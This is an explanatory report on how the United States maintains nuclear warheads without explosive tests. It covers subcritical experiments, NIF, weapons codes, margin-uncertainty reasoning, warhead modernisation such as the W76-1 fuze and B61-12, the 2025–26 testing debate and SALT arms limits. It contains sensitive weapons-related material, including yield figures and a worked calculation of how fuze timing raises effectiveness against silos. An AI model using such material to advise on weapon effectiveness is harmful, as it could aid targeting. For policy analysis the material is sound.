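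When an inspector finds a change in a weapon part, determining whether the weapon would still work requires experiments on how materials behave during an explosion.

### Imploding metals without a nuclear explosion

The Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility at Los Alamos takes X-ray images of full-size mock primaries as they implode. Engineers replace the plutonium with another heavy metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Two accelerators at right angles produce X-ray pulses strong enough to pass through the imploding metal, and the images record its shape and density. The test is called "hydrodynamic" because metal under the pressure of the implosion flows like a liquid. The substitute does not behave exactly as plutonium does, so scientists also need experiments on plutonium itself.

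Scientists hold subcritical experiments about 1,000 feet below the Nevada desert, in tunnels originally dug for nuclear tests. *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025) describes how the method developed. Scientists fired the first experiments in small side chambers, then filled each chamber with grout and abandoned it. Later they lowered the devices into holes in the tunnel floor. Today they fire the explosive inside a steel vessel in a reusable room, then seal the used vessel at the end of a tunnel. A pair of X-ray machines called Cygnus, which the laboratory installed in 2003 for a single experiment, still photographs the plutonium as the explosive compresses it.

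Los Alamos held the first subcritical experiment in July 1997. The 27th, Pollux, took place in December 2012, by Air & Space Forces Magazine's count, and the 34th in May 2024. The rate fell from nearly two a year to about one every twenty months. The 34th was still the last publicly known experiment when Exchange Monitor, a trade publication on the weapons complex, reported on the subject in late 2025. Los Alamos planned a series of five more, starting in early 2026. According to DNFSB (2026), the federal board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, the government is also preparing for a faster pace, with a second hoist to carry more people and equipment to the tunnels.

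Two new machines should fill gaps that Cygnus leaves. ZEUS, which Los Alamos expects to have fully working within a few years, will send a burst of neutrons through the plutonium as it implodes. The neutrons will cause fissions that emit gamma rays, and a detector will measure how quickly the gamma rays die away. Scientists can use that rate to calculate k, which shows how close the plutonium came to a self-sustaining reaction. Scorpius, a 400-foot accelerator due in the early 2030s, will take four X-ray images late in the implosion, when the plutonium is too dense for Cygnus to photograph well. Even with the new machines, the experiments will not reach the point at which boosting starts. According to Gibson, scientists also use subcritical experiments to evaluate new design concepts.

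### Fusion at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore lets scientists study burning fusion fuel. It fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The inside of the cylinder heats up and emits X-rays, which strike a capsule about two millimetres across. The capsule's outer layer flies off, the rest collapses inwards, and the deuterium and tritium at the centre become hot and dense enough to fuse.

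In December 2022 NIF produced more fusion energy than the laser had delivered to the target, a result its scientists call ignition. Its record is 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy, produced with 2.08 megajoules of laser energy on 7 April 2025, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). That is still far less than the electricity needed to run the laser. It equals the energy of about two kilograms of TNT, and a 150-kiloton explosion releases roughly 73 million times as much.

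The scientists reached the record partly by correcting a fault in the capsule design that they had found through simulations, according to the Russian news report *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026). Earlier capsules contained a thin layer of tungsten with sharp edges. The simulations suggested that those edges caused the shell to mix with the fuel and cool it. Engineers then made capsules in which the tungsten content rises and falls gradually, and two experiments with them produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the nearest comparable shot with the old design.

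NIF also shows that simulations can be wrong. Livermore's scientists had calculated that the laser would achieve ignition by 2012, but their first campaign ended that year with yields far below those predicted. They needed another decade of experiments to find and correct the causes. They had no data from successful laser ignition to check their codes against. Weapon designers do have measurements from full explosions, but they lose that advantage if a new design differs greatly from those tested.

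Weapons scientists use NIF to compare burning fuel with the calculations in their codes, squeeze metals to extreme pressures, and expose weapon parts to bursts of radiation. Brunton, the facility's director, reports in a February 2026 presentation, *National Ignition Facility Update*, that one recent shot helped certify that a new warhead, the W87-1, could survive such a burst. Livermore has also used NIF for an experiment on weapons-grade plutonium to assess how well a warhead would withstand enemy missile defences, according to Exchange Monitor's *Lawrence Livermore's National Ignition Facility completes plutonium experiment* (2025).

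By early 2026, damage to NIF's optics had forced its staff to limit the laser temporarily to 1.9 megajoules, below its full energy, while they repaired the 32 worst-affected beamlines. Brunton attributes the damage to debris and says delays in maintenance funding had kept staff from dealing with the risk in time. An upgrade planned for 2032 would raise the laser energy to 2.6 megajoules, and he expects the upgraded laser to produce more than 30 megajoules of fusion energy.

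### Codes and the archive of past tests

Every experiment leaves out part of a real nuclear explosion:

| Source of evidence | What scientists can examine | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Parts from real, ageing warheads | An implosion and any nuclear yield |
| X-ray images of mock primaries | A full-size implosion | Plutonium |
| Subcritical experiments | Plutonium compressed by explosive | A self-sustaining reaction and boosting |
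| NIF | Burning fusion fuel | Fission and the scale of a weapon |
| Records of past tests | A complete nuclear explosion | Today's aged or remade parts |

Scientists put the properties they have measured in the laboratory into a computer program called a weapons code. The code divides a warhead into millions of small cells and calculates the pressure, temperature, motion and nuclear reactions in each one. It then moves forward by a tiny fraction of a second and repeats the calculation, continuing until it has calculated the final yield.

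Scientists then run the same code on an old test and compare the result with the measurements. The United States has 1,054 tests to draw on. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reports that 928 of them took place in Nevada, 828 of those underground, and that scientists still use the data to correct their models. If a code reproduces many tests of different designs without special adjustment, scientists have grounds to trust it for a warhead that resembles those designs.

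During the testing years, designers often handled uncertain physics by putting an adjustable number into the code and setting it so that the answer matched the test. For decades, some test results seemed to violate the conservation of energy. Designers could still produce working weapons, because the next explosion would expose a bad adjustment. Joseph Martz, an engineer who joined Los Alamos in the 1980s, told Gibson that nuclear testing was "the world's biggest shortcut", since nobody had to understand every detail of a weapon that had worked. After 1992, the laboratories had to replace those adjustments with physics they could measure separately. In the 2000s, a Livermore team found an explanation for the energy anomaly.

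That work needed far faster computers. Designers in the 1980s usually treated a weapon as symmetrical, which reduces a three-dimensional problem to two dimensions. A crack or corrosion on one side breaks the symmetry, so the simulation has to be three-dimensional. The table gives the speed of some of the programme's machines on a standard test, in trillions of operations per second.

| Computer | Laboratory | Year of measurement | Speed (trillion operations per second) |
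|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | 1997 | 1.07 |
| BlueGene/L | Livermore | 2005 | 281 |
| Roadrunner | Los Alamos | 2008 | 1,026 |
| Sequoia | Livermore | 2012 | 16,300 |
| Sierra | Livermore | 2018 | 94,600 |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 2024 | 1,742,000 |

Computing speed grew about 1.6 million-fold in 27 years, doubling every 16 months. Scientists use this speed to simulate warheads in finer detail, and to simulate the same warhead thousands of times with slightly different inputs to see how far the answers spread.

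El Capitan has more than 43,000 processors, each about as fast as an H100 at the precisions common in AI training. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters, so the nuclear weapons laboratory that runs El Capitan would need either AI inspectors or an exemption.

### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories have to decide whether a simulation code's estimate is good enough. Since the early 2000s, they have done this by comparing two quantities for each critical stage of a weapon's operation. The margin, M, is the difference between the expected performance and the minimum that the next stage requires. The uncertainty, U, is how far wrong the laboratories think that difference could be. They want M/U to be comfortably above 1.

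The minimum matters so much because if fission in the primary falls even a little short, the boost gas may not burn properly. The primary then releases much less energy and may not set off the secondary at all.

Take an imaginary warhead, with numbers invented for illustration. Its primary must deliver at least 5.0 units of energy to set off the secondary, and designers expect 8.0. The margin is 3.0. They have two sources of uncertainty: the behaviour of plutonium under pressure, worth 1.2 units, and everything else, worth 0.9. If the two are independent, they combine as follows:

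U = √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5

The ratio is 2.0. Thirty years later, inspectors find ageing that lowers the expected output to 7.1, so the margin shrinks to 2.1 and the ratio to 1.4. A subcritical experiment on old plutonium then confirms the estimate of 7.1 and cuts the plutonium uncertainty from 1.2 to 0.4, which lowers the combined uncertainty to about 1.0.

| Invented example | Expected output | Margin (M) | Uncertainty (U) | M/U |
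|---|---|---|---|---|
| New warhead | 8.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| After ageing | 7.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| After the experiment | 7.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The laboratory ends up slightly more confident in the old warhead than it was in the new one, although the warhead has got worse. If the experiment had shown that the aged primary would deliver only 6.2 units, the margin and the ratio would both have dropped to 1.2, even with the smaller uncertainty. The laboratory might then have raised the margin directly, for instance by supplying more tritium or replacing it more often.

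The result also depends on how scientists combine uncertainties. If the two errors in the example tend to occur together, adding the uncertainties is safer and gives 2.1, which makes the aged warhead's ratio before the experiment exactly 1.0. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Los Alamos and Livermore were still applying the method differently.

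A formula cannot account for a fault that nobody has thought of. If Los Alamos had calculated a ratio for one-point safety early in 1959, the ratio would have left out the effect of where the detonation began, because the laboratory's designers did not yet know that it mattered. To try to reduce this risk, Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's weapons. Each year the directors of those two laboratories and of Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts, assess the stockpile for the government and say whether any problem requires a nuclear test. So far they have not called for one.

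### Tested designs, old data and experienced people

As under the 150-kiloton ceiling, designers can be most confident in a warhead that closely resembles one the United States has already exploded. Modern codes let them calculate much that their predecessors had to test, but they can no longer check changes to a tested design with a nuclear explosion of any size. Keeping warheads reliable is a separate matter from how far the laboratories have still been able to improve them.

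The old data also need care, because much of the archive is on film, paper and magnetic tape, and a lost film cannot be replaced. In the 2010s a Livermore team began to scan films of atmospheric tests from half a century earlier and measure the fireballs again. It found that some of the original analyses were wrong by 20 or 30 per cent.

Knowledge can also disappear when people retire. In the 2000s the government needed to make a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for refurbished W76 warheads. The factory had last made it in the 1980s, had kept few records, and had lost nearly all the staff who knew the process. The Government Accountability Office found that the difficulties delayed the refurbishment by at least a year. The new material did not work properly at first because engineers had unknowingly removed an impurity that the original process had left in.

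Designers face the same problem. Someone who was 30 at the last American test in 1992 is now 64. The laboratories have had younger designers predict the results of old tests before seeing the measurements, and subcritical experiments give staff practice in preparing a device, meeting a deadline and interpreting unexpected data. Thorn and Westervelt expected that small experiments under a permanent ban would delay the loss of design expertise but not prevent it. After more than three decades without tests, the laboratories still assess the stockpile every year, so the strongest version of that fear has not come true, but they also still have people who remember a nuclear test.

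### What stewardship costs

Congress pays for stewardship through an account called Weapons Activities, which also covers factories, warhead production, guards and transport. The account received $20.4 billion in regular funding for the 2026 fiscal year, and a separate tax and spending law added $3.9 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. For 2027 the department requested $27.4 billion, which is 35 per cent more than the regular funding for 2026 and about 13 per cent more than that year's total.

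Much of the money goes to production. The department is running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once and rebuilding its capacity to produce pits. Research, engineering and computing, the part closest to a substitute for test explosions, accounts for $4.57 billion of the request, according to Legis1, a service that follows Congress. The request has no line item for explosive nuclear testing, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026).

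### Russia and China

Russia runs a similar programme but publishes much less about it. Its atomic energy ministry announced five subcritical experiments on Novaya Zemlya between September and December 1998, and officials have acknowledged others since. The weapons laboratory at Sarov operates supercomputers and is building a laser with 192 beams, the same number as NIF. Russian scientists can also check their codes against data from 715 Soviet tests. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. Russia denied this, and the United States has not published the evidence.

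Even less is known about China's work. In the 2010s the weapons institute at Mianyang completed a 48-beam laser with about a tenth of NIF's energy. In early 2025 analysts studying satellite photographs of the city identified a much larger building that looked like another laser fusion facility, with a central hall bigger than NIF's. In 2026 the United States accused China of secretly holding a nuclear test in June 2020 and muffling it to evade seismic monitors. Singh (2026) reports in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* that China called the charge "entirely unfounded".

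China stopped testing in July 1996 after 45 tests, fewer than a twentieth of the American total. Its scientists can buy or build faster computers and larger lasers, but they have data from far fewer full explosions to check the results against. This gives them a stronger technical reason to want more tests than the Americans or Russians have, though it is not evidence that they have conducted any since.

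## Did nuclear weapons improve without test explosions?

The United States has kept its Cold War warheads in service for decades past their planned lifetimes without a nuclear test, and it has made some of them much more effective against hardened targets. The improvements came mainly from fuzes, guidance and other non-nuclear parts, which engineers can test freely. No warhead with a substantially new nuclear design has entered the American stockpile since testing stopped in 1992.

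### Keeping old warheads reliable

The W76 submarine warhead had a planned life of about 20 years, which a life extension programme has stretched to about 60. Engineers in such programmes replace parts before they wear out, usually with near-copies of the originals, so a rebuilt warhead differs slightly from the version that the laboratories exploded in Nevada. Some officials feared that these differences would add up until a warhead no longer worked. Kristensen and Oelrich recount that in the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the weapons laboratories, the defense secretary and Strategic Command argued that some or all warheads would need replacing to keep the arsenal reliable.

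NNSA asked the JASON scientists to study the danger that accumulated changes would make warheads riskier to certify. For each type of warhead in the stockpile, they compared three strategies: refurbishing it with near-identical parts, reusing spare pits and secondaries from other types, and replacing parts with modern designs. *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009) found no evidence that accumulated changes had made the deployed warheads riskier to certify, and expected refurbishment to keep them working for decades. JASON attributed changes in the military's requirements for some warheads to a better understanding of how the weapons had always performed, not to ageing.

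The changes up to that point had been fairly mild. Engineers had replaced mostly non-nuclear parts and some secondaries, but no primaries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades*. JASON also warned that stockpile inspections were becoming inadequate and that an unstable programme was putting the laboratories' expertise at risk.

Refurbishing a warhead does not renew its plutonium if engineers reuse the old pit. In 2006 the laboratories estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years, while JASON's estimate was a century, according to Arms Control Wonk (2006). NNSA noted at the time that chemical explosives also age and uranium parts can corrode.

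JASON was more cautious in a 2019 letter, which NNSA (2020) passed to Congress. By then the laboratories had measured changes in old and artificially aged plutonium. Their codes predicted no imminent problem, but JASON noted that the codes might not be valid for pits so old. Its suggestions for widening the safety margin included changing the boost gas, which the laboratories had already done or begun for the primaries in the stockpile. JASON also suggested modifying the chemical explosive, but advised care because this could make a warhead less like the tested devices that the laboratories had relied on to certify it.

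Congress then funded a fuller study. In *Plutonium Aging* (2026), JASON judged that the plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly". Five years of experiments had shown gradual changes in its properties, but none that cast doubt on how the weapons would perform today. JASON was less definite about later decades. It expects new assessments for each type of weapon by 2030 and wants the laboratories to use the new subcritical machines in Nevada by then if possible, and by 2035 at the latest.

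Liang (2026) writes in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* that the result may complicate NNSA's case for rushing to make new pits. Congress has told the agency to build the capacity to make 80 a year, and one of the two planned factories is provisionally estimated to cost $25 billion. JASON still supports production as insurance.

In 2012, a National Academies committee examined whether the United States could maintain its arsenal without test explosions, how well monitors could detect other countries' explosions, and what those countries might gain from tests that escaped detection. It judged that the United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable for the foreseeable future without nuclear explosions, as long as the government kept funding the necessary people and facilities.

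These findings support Ray Kidder's side of the 1987 dispute at Livermore, since the laboratories have managed without explosive tests for 34 years. They do not resolve his opponents' worry about remanufacture, because the United States has remanufactured few primaries. Los Alamos made 31 pits for the W88 between 2007 and 2011, according to Liang, but nearly all American warheads still contain pits from before 1989, when the main Cold War pit factory closed.

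### Improving weapons around the same explosive

The nuclear explosive is only part of a weapon. Engineers can fly the other parts, such as the fuze, batteries, tail fins and re-entry vehicle, on real missiles and aircraft with dummy material in place of the primary and secondary. No test ban applies to these flights.

The government made use of this as early as 1997, when it put the explosive from an existing bomb into a hardened steel case that could bury itself in the ground before exploding. The resulting B61-11 replaced a bomb with more than twenty times its yield, because an explosion below the surface sends much more of its energy into the ground. The table lists this bomb and four later weapons, with published estimates of their yields.

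| Weapon | Production began | Estimated maximum yield (kilotons) | What changed | Nuclear explosive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B61-11 bomb | 1997 | 400 | Ground-penetrating case | Taken from the B61-7 |
| W76-1 missile warhead | 2008 | 90 | Fuze that adjusts the height of the explosion | Refurbished W76 |
| W76-2 missile warhead | 2019 | 5 to 8 | Much lower yield | Modified W76-1 |
| B61-12 bomb | 2021 | 50 | Guided tail | Refurbished from the B61-4 |
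| B61-13 bomb | 2025 | 360 | Guided tail | Taken from the B61-7 |

#### The W76-1 fuze

Officials presented the life extension programme that produced the W76-1 as a way to keep the W76 warhead safe and reliable. The W76-1 also has a new fuze, which Center for Public Integrity reporters describe as sensors, batteries and computing equipment that choose the best height for the explosion.

The old fuze fired at a height set in advance. A missile warhead descends at a slant, so one that is going to land slightly too far away reaches that height after it has passed the target. The new fuze estimates the error while the warhead is still high up, and can set off the explosion earlier, as the warhead passes overhead. Suppose that the warhead descends at 30 degrees and would land 150 metres beyond a missile silo. Its height as it crosses the silo is:

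150 × tan 30° ≈ 87 metres

An explosion at that moment is 87 metres from the silo instead of 150. Under the cube rule linking yield to distance, this has the same effect as increasing the yield roughly fivefold, with the same nuclear explosive. The fuze cannot correct for a warhead that would fall short, so it works best if planners aim slightly long.

Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017), in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, estimate that the new technology raised the overall killing power of American ballistic missiles "by a factor of roughly three". The exact factor is uncertain because it depends on the accuracy of the missiles and the strength of Russian silos, both of which are secret.

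There is better evidence that the military wanted the fuze for this purpose. In budget documents for 2016, the Pentagon credited the fuze with adding "an efficient hard target kill capability" to submarine missiles, according to Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities*. George Nanos, who later directed Los Alamos, explained in 1997 that the original fuze could place the explosion at the right height only for cities and industry. An NNSA spokesperson declined to comment on the 2017 estimate.

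Experts disagree about whether the change is welcome. Some told the Center for Public Integrity that it could allow a smaller arsenal, since planners would need fewer warheads per target. In FAS's *Warhead “Super-Fuze” Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force*, Kristensen warns that other countries will increasingly see the submarines as first-strike weapons and plan for the worst case.

#### Guided bombs and a smaller warhead

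The B61-12 bomb is effective because its tail steers it as it falls. Earlier versions were unguided, and one that it replaces, the B61-7, had a maximum yield of about 360 kilotons. If guidance halves the typical miss distance, a 50-kiloton bomb is as effective against a hardened target as an unguided 400-kiloton one, and published estimates suggest that the actual improvement was larger. Accuracy helps less against targets spread over a wide area. In 2023 the government decided to also build the B61-13, which combines the new tail with the older, more powerful explosive.

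The W76-2 is different because the change was inside the nuclear explosive. Analysts think engineers stopped the secondary from contributing, so the weapon releases little more than its primary's energy, but the government has not confirmed this. Taking away a stage is much easier to certify than adding one, since the primary had already worked in tests of the complete W76. In 2009, JASON had listed lower yield as a requirement the laboratories might face. The Trump administration asked for the weapon in February 2018, and the first one was ready a year later.

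Supporters of the W76-2 wanted a more credible response to a limited Russian nuclear strike. Critics replied that Russia could not tell whether an approaching Trident missile carried small warheads or large ones. Either way, the military obtained a capability it had asked for, without a test explosion.

### Designing new warheads

Congress began to fund the Reliable Replacement Warhead in the 2005 fiscal year. Cold War designers had squeezed as much yield as they could into small, light weapons, which often left thin performance margins. The new warhead would be heavier for its yield, easier to manufacture and harder for a thief to use. Supporters expected its larger margins to reduce the chance that a future test would be needed.

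They were proposing to rely more on a larger margin and less on past tests. A larger margin protects against small calculation errors, but designers may understand those errors less well if the warhead differs from those they have exploded. In March 2007 NNSA chose a Livermore design over a competing one from Los Alamos, largely because it had closer links to past tests.

Even so, JASON was not satisfied with the plan for certifying the replacement warhead. Its review, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *JASON Questions RRW* (2007), called for new experiments, better computer tools and a clearer understanding of how their results related to the old test data. Congress refused further money for the warhead, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2009. Physics Today's *JASON advisers say nuclear arsenal is good to go for decades* describes JASON's findings that year as support for the programme's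 critics, who thought life extension was enough. Nobody finished the warhead, so its history does not show whether the laboratories could have certified it.

JASON did not rule out replacement in 2009. It thought the difficulty of certifying a warhead depended on the design's details and margins, whichever strategy the designers followed. It added that some options would require a better understanding of boosting, the stage that subcritical experiments cannot reach.

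Two current programmes will test these judgements. One is the W87-1, which is due to replace the W78 on land-based missiles in the early 2030s. NNSA plans to build the warhead with all new main nuclear parts, including the pits, but its primary will closely follow that of the W87, which the laboratories tested before 1992. The W87-1 will therefore test the 1987 worry about remanufacture in practice, but it is much weaker evidence about whether designers can invent a new primary.

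The W93, planned for submarines in the mid-2030s, is the first American warhead programme since the Cold War to receive a new number. The government has said that the warhead's main nuclear parts will draw on designs that are in service or were previously tested, and that it will not need a nuclear test. Designers could still combine those parts in a new way or put them in a new re-entry vehicle, and they would then have to establish more by calculation. The public record does not show how much the design will change in these ways.

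France has already completed something similar. It held its last six tests in 1995 and 1996, partly to check a deliberately conservative warhead concept. It then developed new warheads from that concept without testing the finished versions, and put them on aircraft in 2009 and on submarines in 2016. France fielded new warheads under a test ban, but its designers had gathered the crucial data before the ban began.

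The 2012 National Academies committee expected this pattern. It thought experienced nuclear powers were unlikely to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside the range of their past tests without several test explosions of more than a kiloton. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* cites that finding to support the test ban, and accepts that designing a new warhead without tests is difficult but not impossible.

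### The dispute over resuming tests

On 30 October 2025, hours before he met Xi Jinping, President Trump announced on social media that he had told the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department conducts nuclear tests, while the Pentagon tests missiles. Russia had also just announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, neither involving a nuclear explosion. Trump said in an interview the next day that the United States would test because other countries did. His energy secretary soon suggested that he had meant experiments without a nuclear explosion.

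Other officials were later more open to explosive tests. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the United States would match what he alleged were low-yield Russian and Chinese tests, but he ruled out a return to multi-megaton explosions in the atmosphere (Tandon, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, 2026). In March Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, told the Senate that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like (Reuters, *State Dept*, 2026). By October the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) still described a resumption of testing as a threat. More than a year after Trump's announcement, the United States had not carried out an explosive test.

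#### Reliability

Vice-President Vance defended the announcement by saying that a country sometimes has to test its arsenal to make sure it works, although he added that the American arsenal does work. The laboratory directors assess every year whether it does, and they have never asked for a nuclear test. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, told senators at his 2025 confirmation hearing that he would not advise testing because the United States had collected more data than anyone else.

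The case for a test to check the reliability of existing warheads is weak. NNSA has an interest in defending the programme it runs, but the laboratories resisted tighter test limits in the 1980s, so their present view is not simply a long-standing preference. JASON and the National Academies, both outside the programme, reached similar conclusions.

#### Matching Russia and China

Yeaw and DiNanno argued instead that the United States was at an "intolerable disadvantage" if its rivals tested and it did not. Russia and China deny the accusations, and nobody has independently confirmed them. Even if they are true, the size of the disadvantage depends on what a country can learn from very small explosions. The table summarises judgements on this from a 2002 National Academy of Sciences report, reprinted by the Arms Control Association, for countries with long test experience.

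| Largest tests | What an experienced country could achieve |
|---|---|
| Subcritical only | Studies of materials, and limited insight into boosted weapons |
| Below 0.1 tons | Safety tests, and validation of an unboosted weapon of about 10 tons |
| 0.1 to 10 tons | Validation of an unboosted weapon of about 100 tons |
| 10 tons to 1–2 kilotons | Partial development of primaries for two-stage weapons |
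| 1–2 to 20 kilotons | Full development of some primaries and of low-yield two-stage weapons |
| Above 20 kilotons | New configurations of boosted and two-stage weapons |

On this assessment, tests below 10 tons would do little for the three largest nuclear powers, which have no obvious use for such small weapons. Tests of several hundred tons would be more useful. The argument for matching a rival therefore depends heavily on the yield of the alleged tests, and the officials have not published enough to show that Russia or China gained much from them.

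Renewed American testing could also help other countries more than the United States. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to test in turn and catch up on American knowledge. President Putin said on 5 November 2025 that Russia would respond if the United States or another party to the test-ban treaty tested, and the Russian foreign ministry repeated this in September 2026, according to Interfax's *МИД отметил, что РФ продолжает соблюдать свой добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания*.

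The Arms Control Association estimates that the United States would need at least 18 months to conduct even a simple demonstration test. A fully instrumented multi-kiloton test could take three years or more and cost several hundred million dollars.

#### Effects on modern electronics

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, wants the US to test nuclear weapons mainly to learn how modern electronics would withstand an explosion, rather than to improve warheads. Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026) reports his argument from a conference that November. Past tests showed which vehicles, radios and hospital machines survived a nuclear explosion, but engineers built their damage models for transistors thousands of times larger than those in a modern phone. He fears that another country could disable American equipment in a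 war by setting off a weapon in space.

The annual assessments do not address Luckey's concern, because they cover the warheads and not the equipment that warheads might damage. But an underground test would not recreate his example. A nuclear explosion in space produces a widespread electrical pulse when its gamma rays knock electrons out of the air below and the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths. Reproducing that pulse with a weapon would break the 1963 treaty against tests in the atmosphere and space. DiNanno told the Senate that officials had not discussed atmospheric tests. Engineers can expose equipment to artificial pulses and radiation without a nuclear explosion, and Luckey's concern is a good reason to do more of that.

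### What the zero-yield limit prevented, slowed and left free

A zero-yield limit on testing barely restricted the parts around the explosive. The American military gained a better fuze and guided bombs while fully observing the testing moratorium, and its rivals may improve their missiles in the same way. Engineers could also still reduce the yield of a tested weapon. An agreement to restrain the military value of an arsenal would also have had to cover missile accuracy and fuzes.

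The limit probably slowed changes to primaries. JASON wanted more experiments before it would trust the replacement warhead, and in 2009 it estimated that installing new safety and security features inside the nuclear explosives across the whole stockpile would take over a decade. The United States had also lost its pit factory, which caused delays that testing could not have fixed.

Countries without a long test record find it hardest to improve their weapons without testing. They cannot easily progress from a simple fission bomb to a boosted weapon, and then to a two-stage warhead light enough for a long-range missile. North Korea announced that it had a hydrogen bomb for its missiles only after it had begun a series of six tests. The moratorium did not prevent those tests, but testing has become rare. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, fewer than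 12 of them in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

It is harder to say what the end of testing prevented in the United States. The country put several new warhead designs into production between 1976 and 1992, under the 150-kiloton ceiling, and has fielded none since. This fits the National Academies' view that new types of weapon need tests. But the Soviet Union collapsed just as testing stopped, which left the military with much less need for new warheads. Congress also banned development of new low-yield weapons from 1993 to 2003 and later cancelled the replacement warhead. The clearest sign that the end of testing itself mattered is that the government favoured the replacement warhead design with closer links to past tests and promised to draw on tested designs for the W93.

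## What did the SALT and START ceilings restrain?

The SALT agreements limited launchers, which left room for the number of warheads to grow. Between 1972 and 1990, the number of American strategic warheads nearly doubled and the Soviet number roughly quadrupled, mostly because both countries put several warheads on each missile. The START treaties later required cuts in deployed warheads.

### SALT I and the launcher freeze

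SALT I's Interim Agreement of May 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build new silos for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). It held the United States to 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Each side could add submarine launch tubes if it retired older launchers. The Soviet Union could increase its tubes from 740 to 950. The United States could increase its tubes from 656 to 710 by giving up 54 old ICBM silos, according to an official American account republished by the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

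The Soviet Union therefore had the higher limit in both categories. American negotiators could accept this because the agreement left out heavy bombers, of which the United States had far more, and did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. It also left out mobile ICBMs, which the Americans wanted to ban because they would be hard to monitor. The Soviet delegation argued that a freeze should not apply to weapons that neither side had. The United States could only declare that it would consider the deployment of mobile ICBMs inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

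SALT I allowed both sides to put new missiles in old silos. They agreed not to increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent, but left unclear whether depth and diameter could both grow. Increasing both by 15 per cent gives a silo 52 per cent more volume. The Soviet Union soon installed much larger missiles in rebuilt silos. SALT II later limited the increase in volume to 32 per cent, the same increase that results from widening a silo by 15 per cent without deepening it.

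### More warheads on each missile

A missile with a MIRV payload carries a small manoeuvring platform on top of its last rocket stage. The platform aims at the first target and releases a warhead, then changes its speed and direction slightly and releases the next. A satellite photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads the missile inside carries.

The United States developed MIRVs in the 1960s, before the launcher freeze, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and deployed the first in 1970. In 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to two defensive sites with 100 launchers each, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*. That removed much of the original reason for MIRVs, but they were now the easiest way to add warheads without adding launchers.

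In 1970 American negotiators proposed a ban on MIRVs with on-site inspections, which Moscow was unlikely to accept. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested MIRVs, offered a ban on production that would have left it free to test. Neither government pressed hard for a compromise. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about the consequences of MIRVs.

By the late 1970s the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon submarine missiles:

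550 × 3 + 496 × 10 ≈ 6,600 warheads

Those 1,046 launchers had previously held missiles that could each strike one target. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s, and its larger missiles had room for more of them. It had 308 silos for its heaviest missile, the SS-18, which could together hold 3,080 warheads at ten per missile.

| Year | American strategic warheads | Soviet strategic warheads |
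|---|---|---|
| 1972 | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |
| 1979 | about 9,200 | about 5,000 |
| 1990 | 10,563 | 10,271 |

The figures for 1972 and 1979 are Pentagon estimates from those years. The 1990 figures come from data the two governments exchanged for START I, whose rules undercounted weapons on bombers. Estimates that include all bomber weapons put the American total for 1990 at around 12,000.

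MIRVs also made a first strike more tempting. If an attacker assigns two warheads to each silo, one missile with ten warheads can threaten five enemy missiles. The side that waits may therefore lose most of its land-based force.

### SALT II and limits on MIRVs

SALT II, signed in June 1979, set one ceiling inside another. The treaty text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, gives these numbers:

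| Ceiling | What counted towards it |
|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | ICBM launchers, submarine launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles |
| 1,320 | MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles |
| 1,200 | MIRVed missiles only |
| 820 | MIRVed ICBMs only |

Cruise missiles are small pilotless aircraft that carry a warhead. Those with a range above 600 kilometres counted as long-range under the treaty. President Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on the figures 2,400 and 1,320 at Vladivostok in November 1974, according to the historical summary *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

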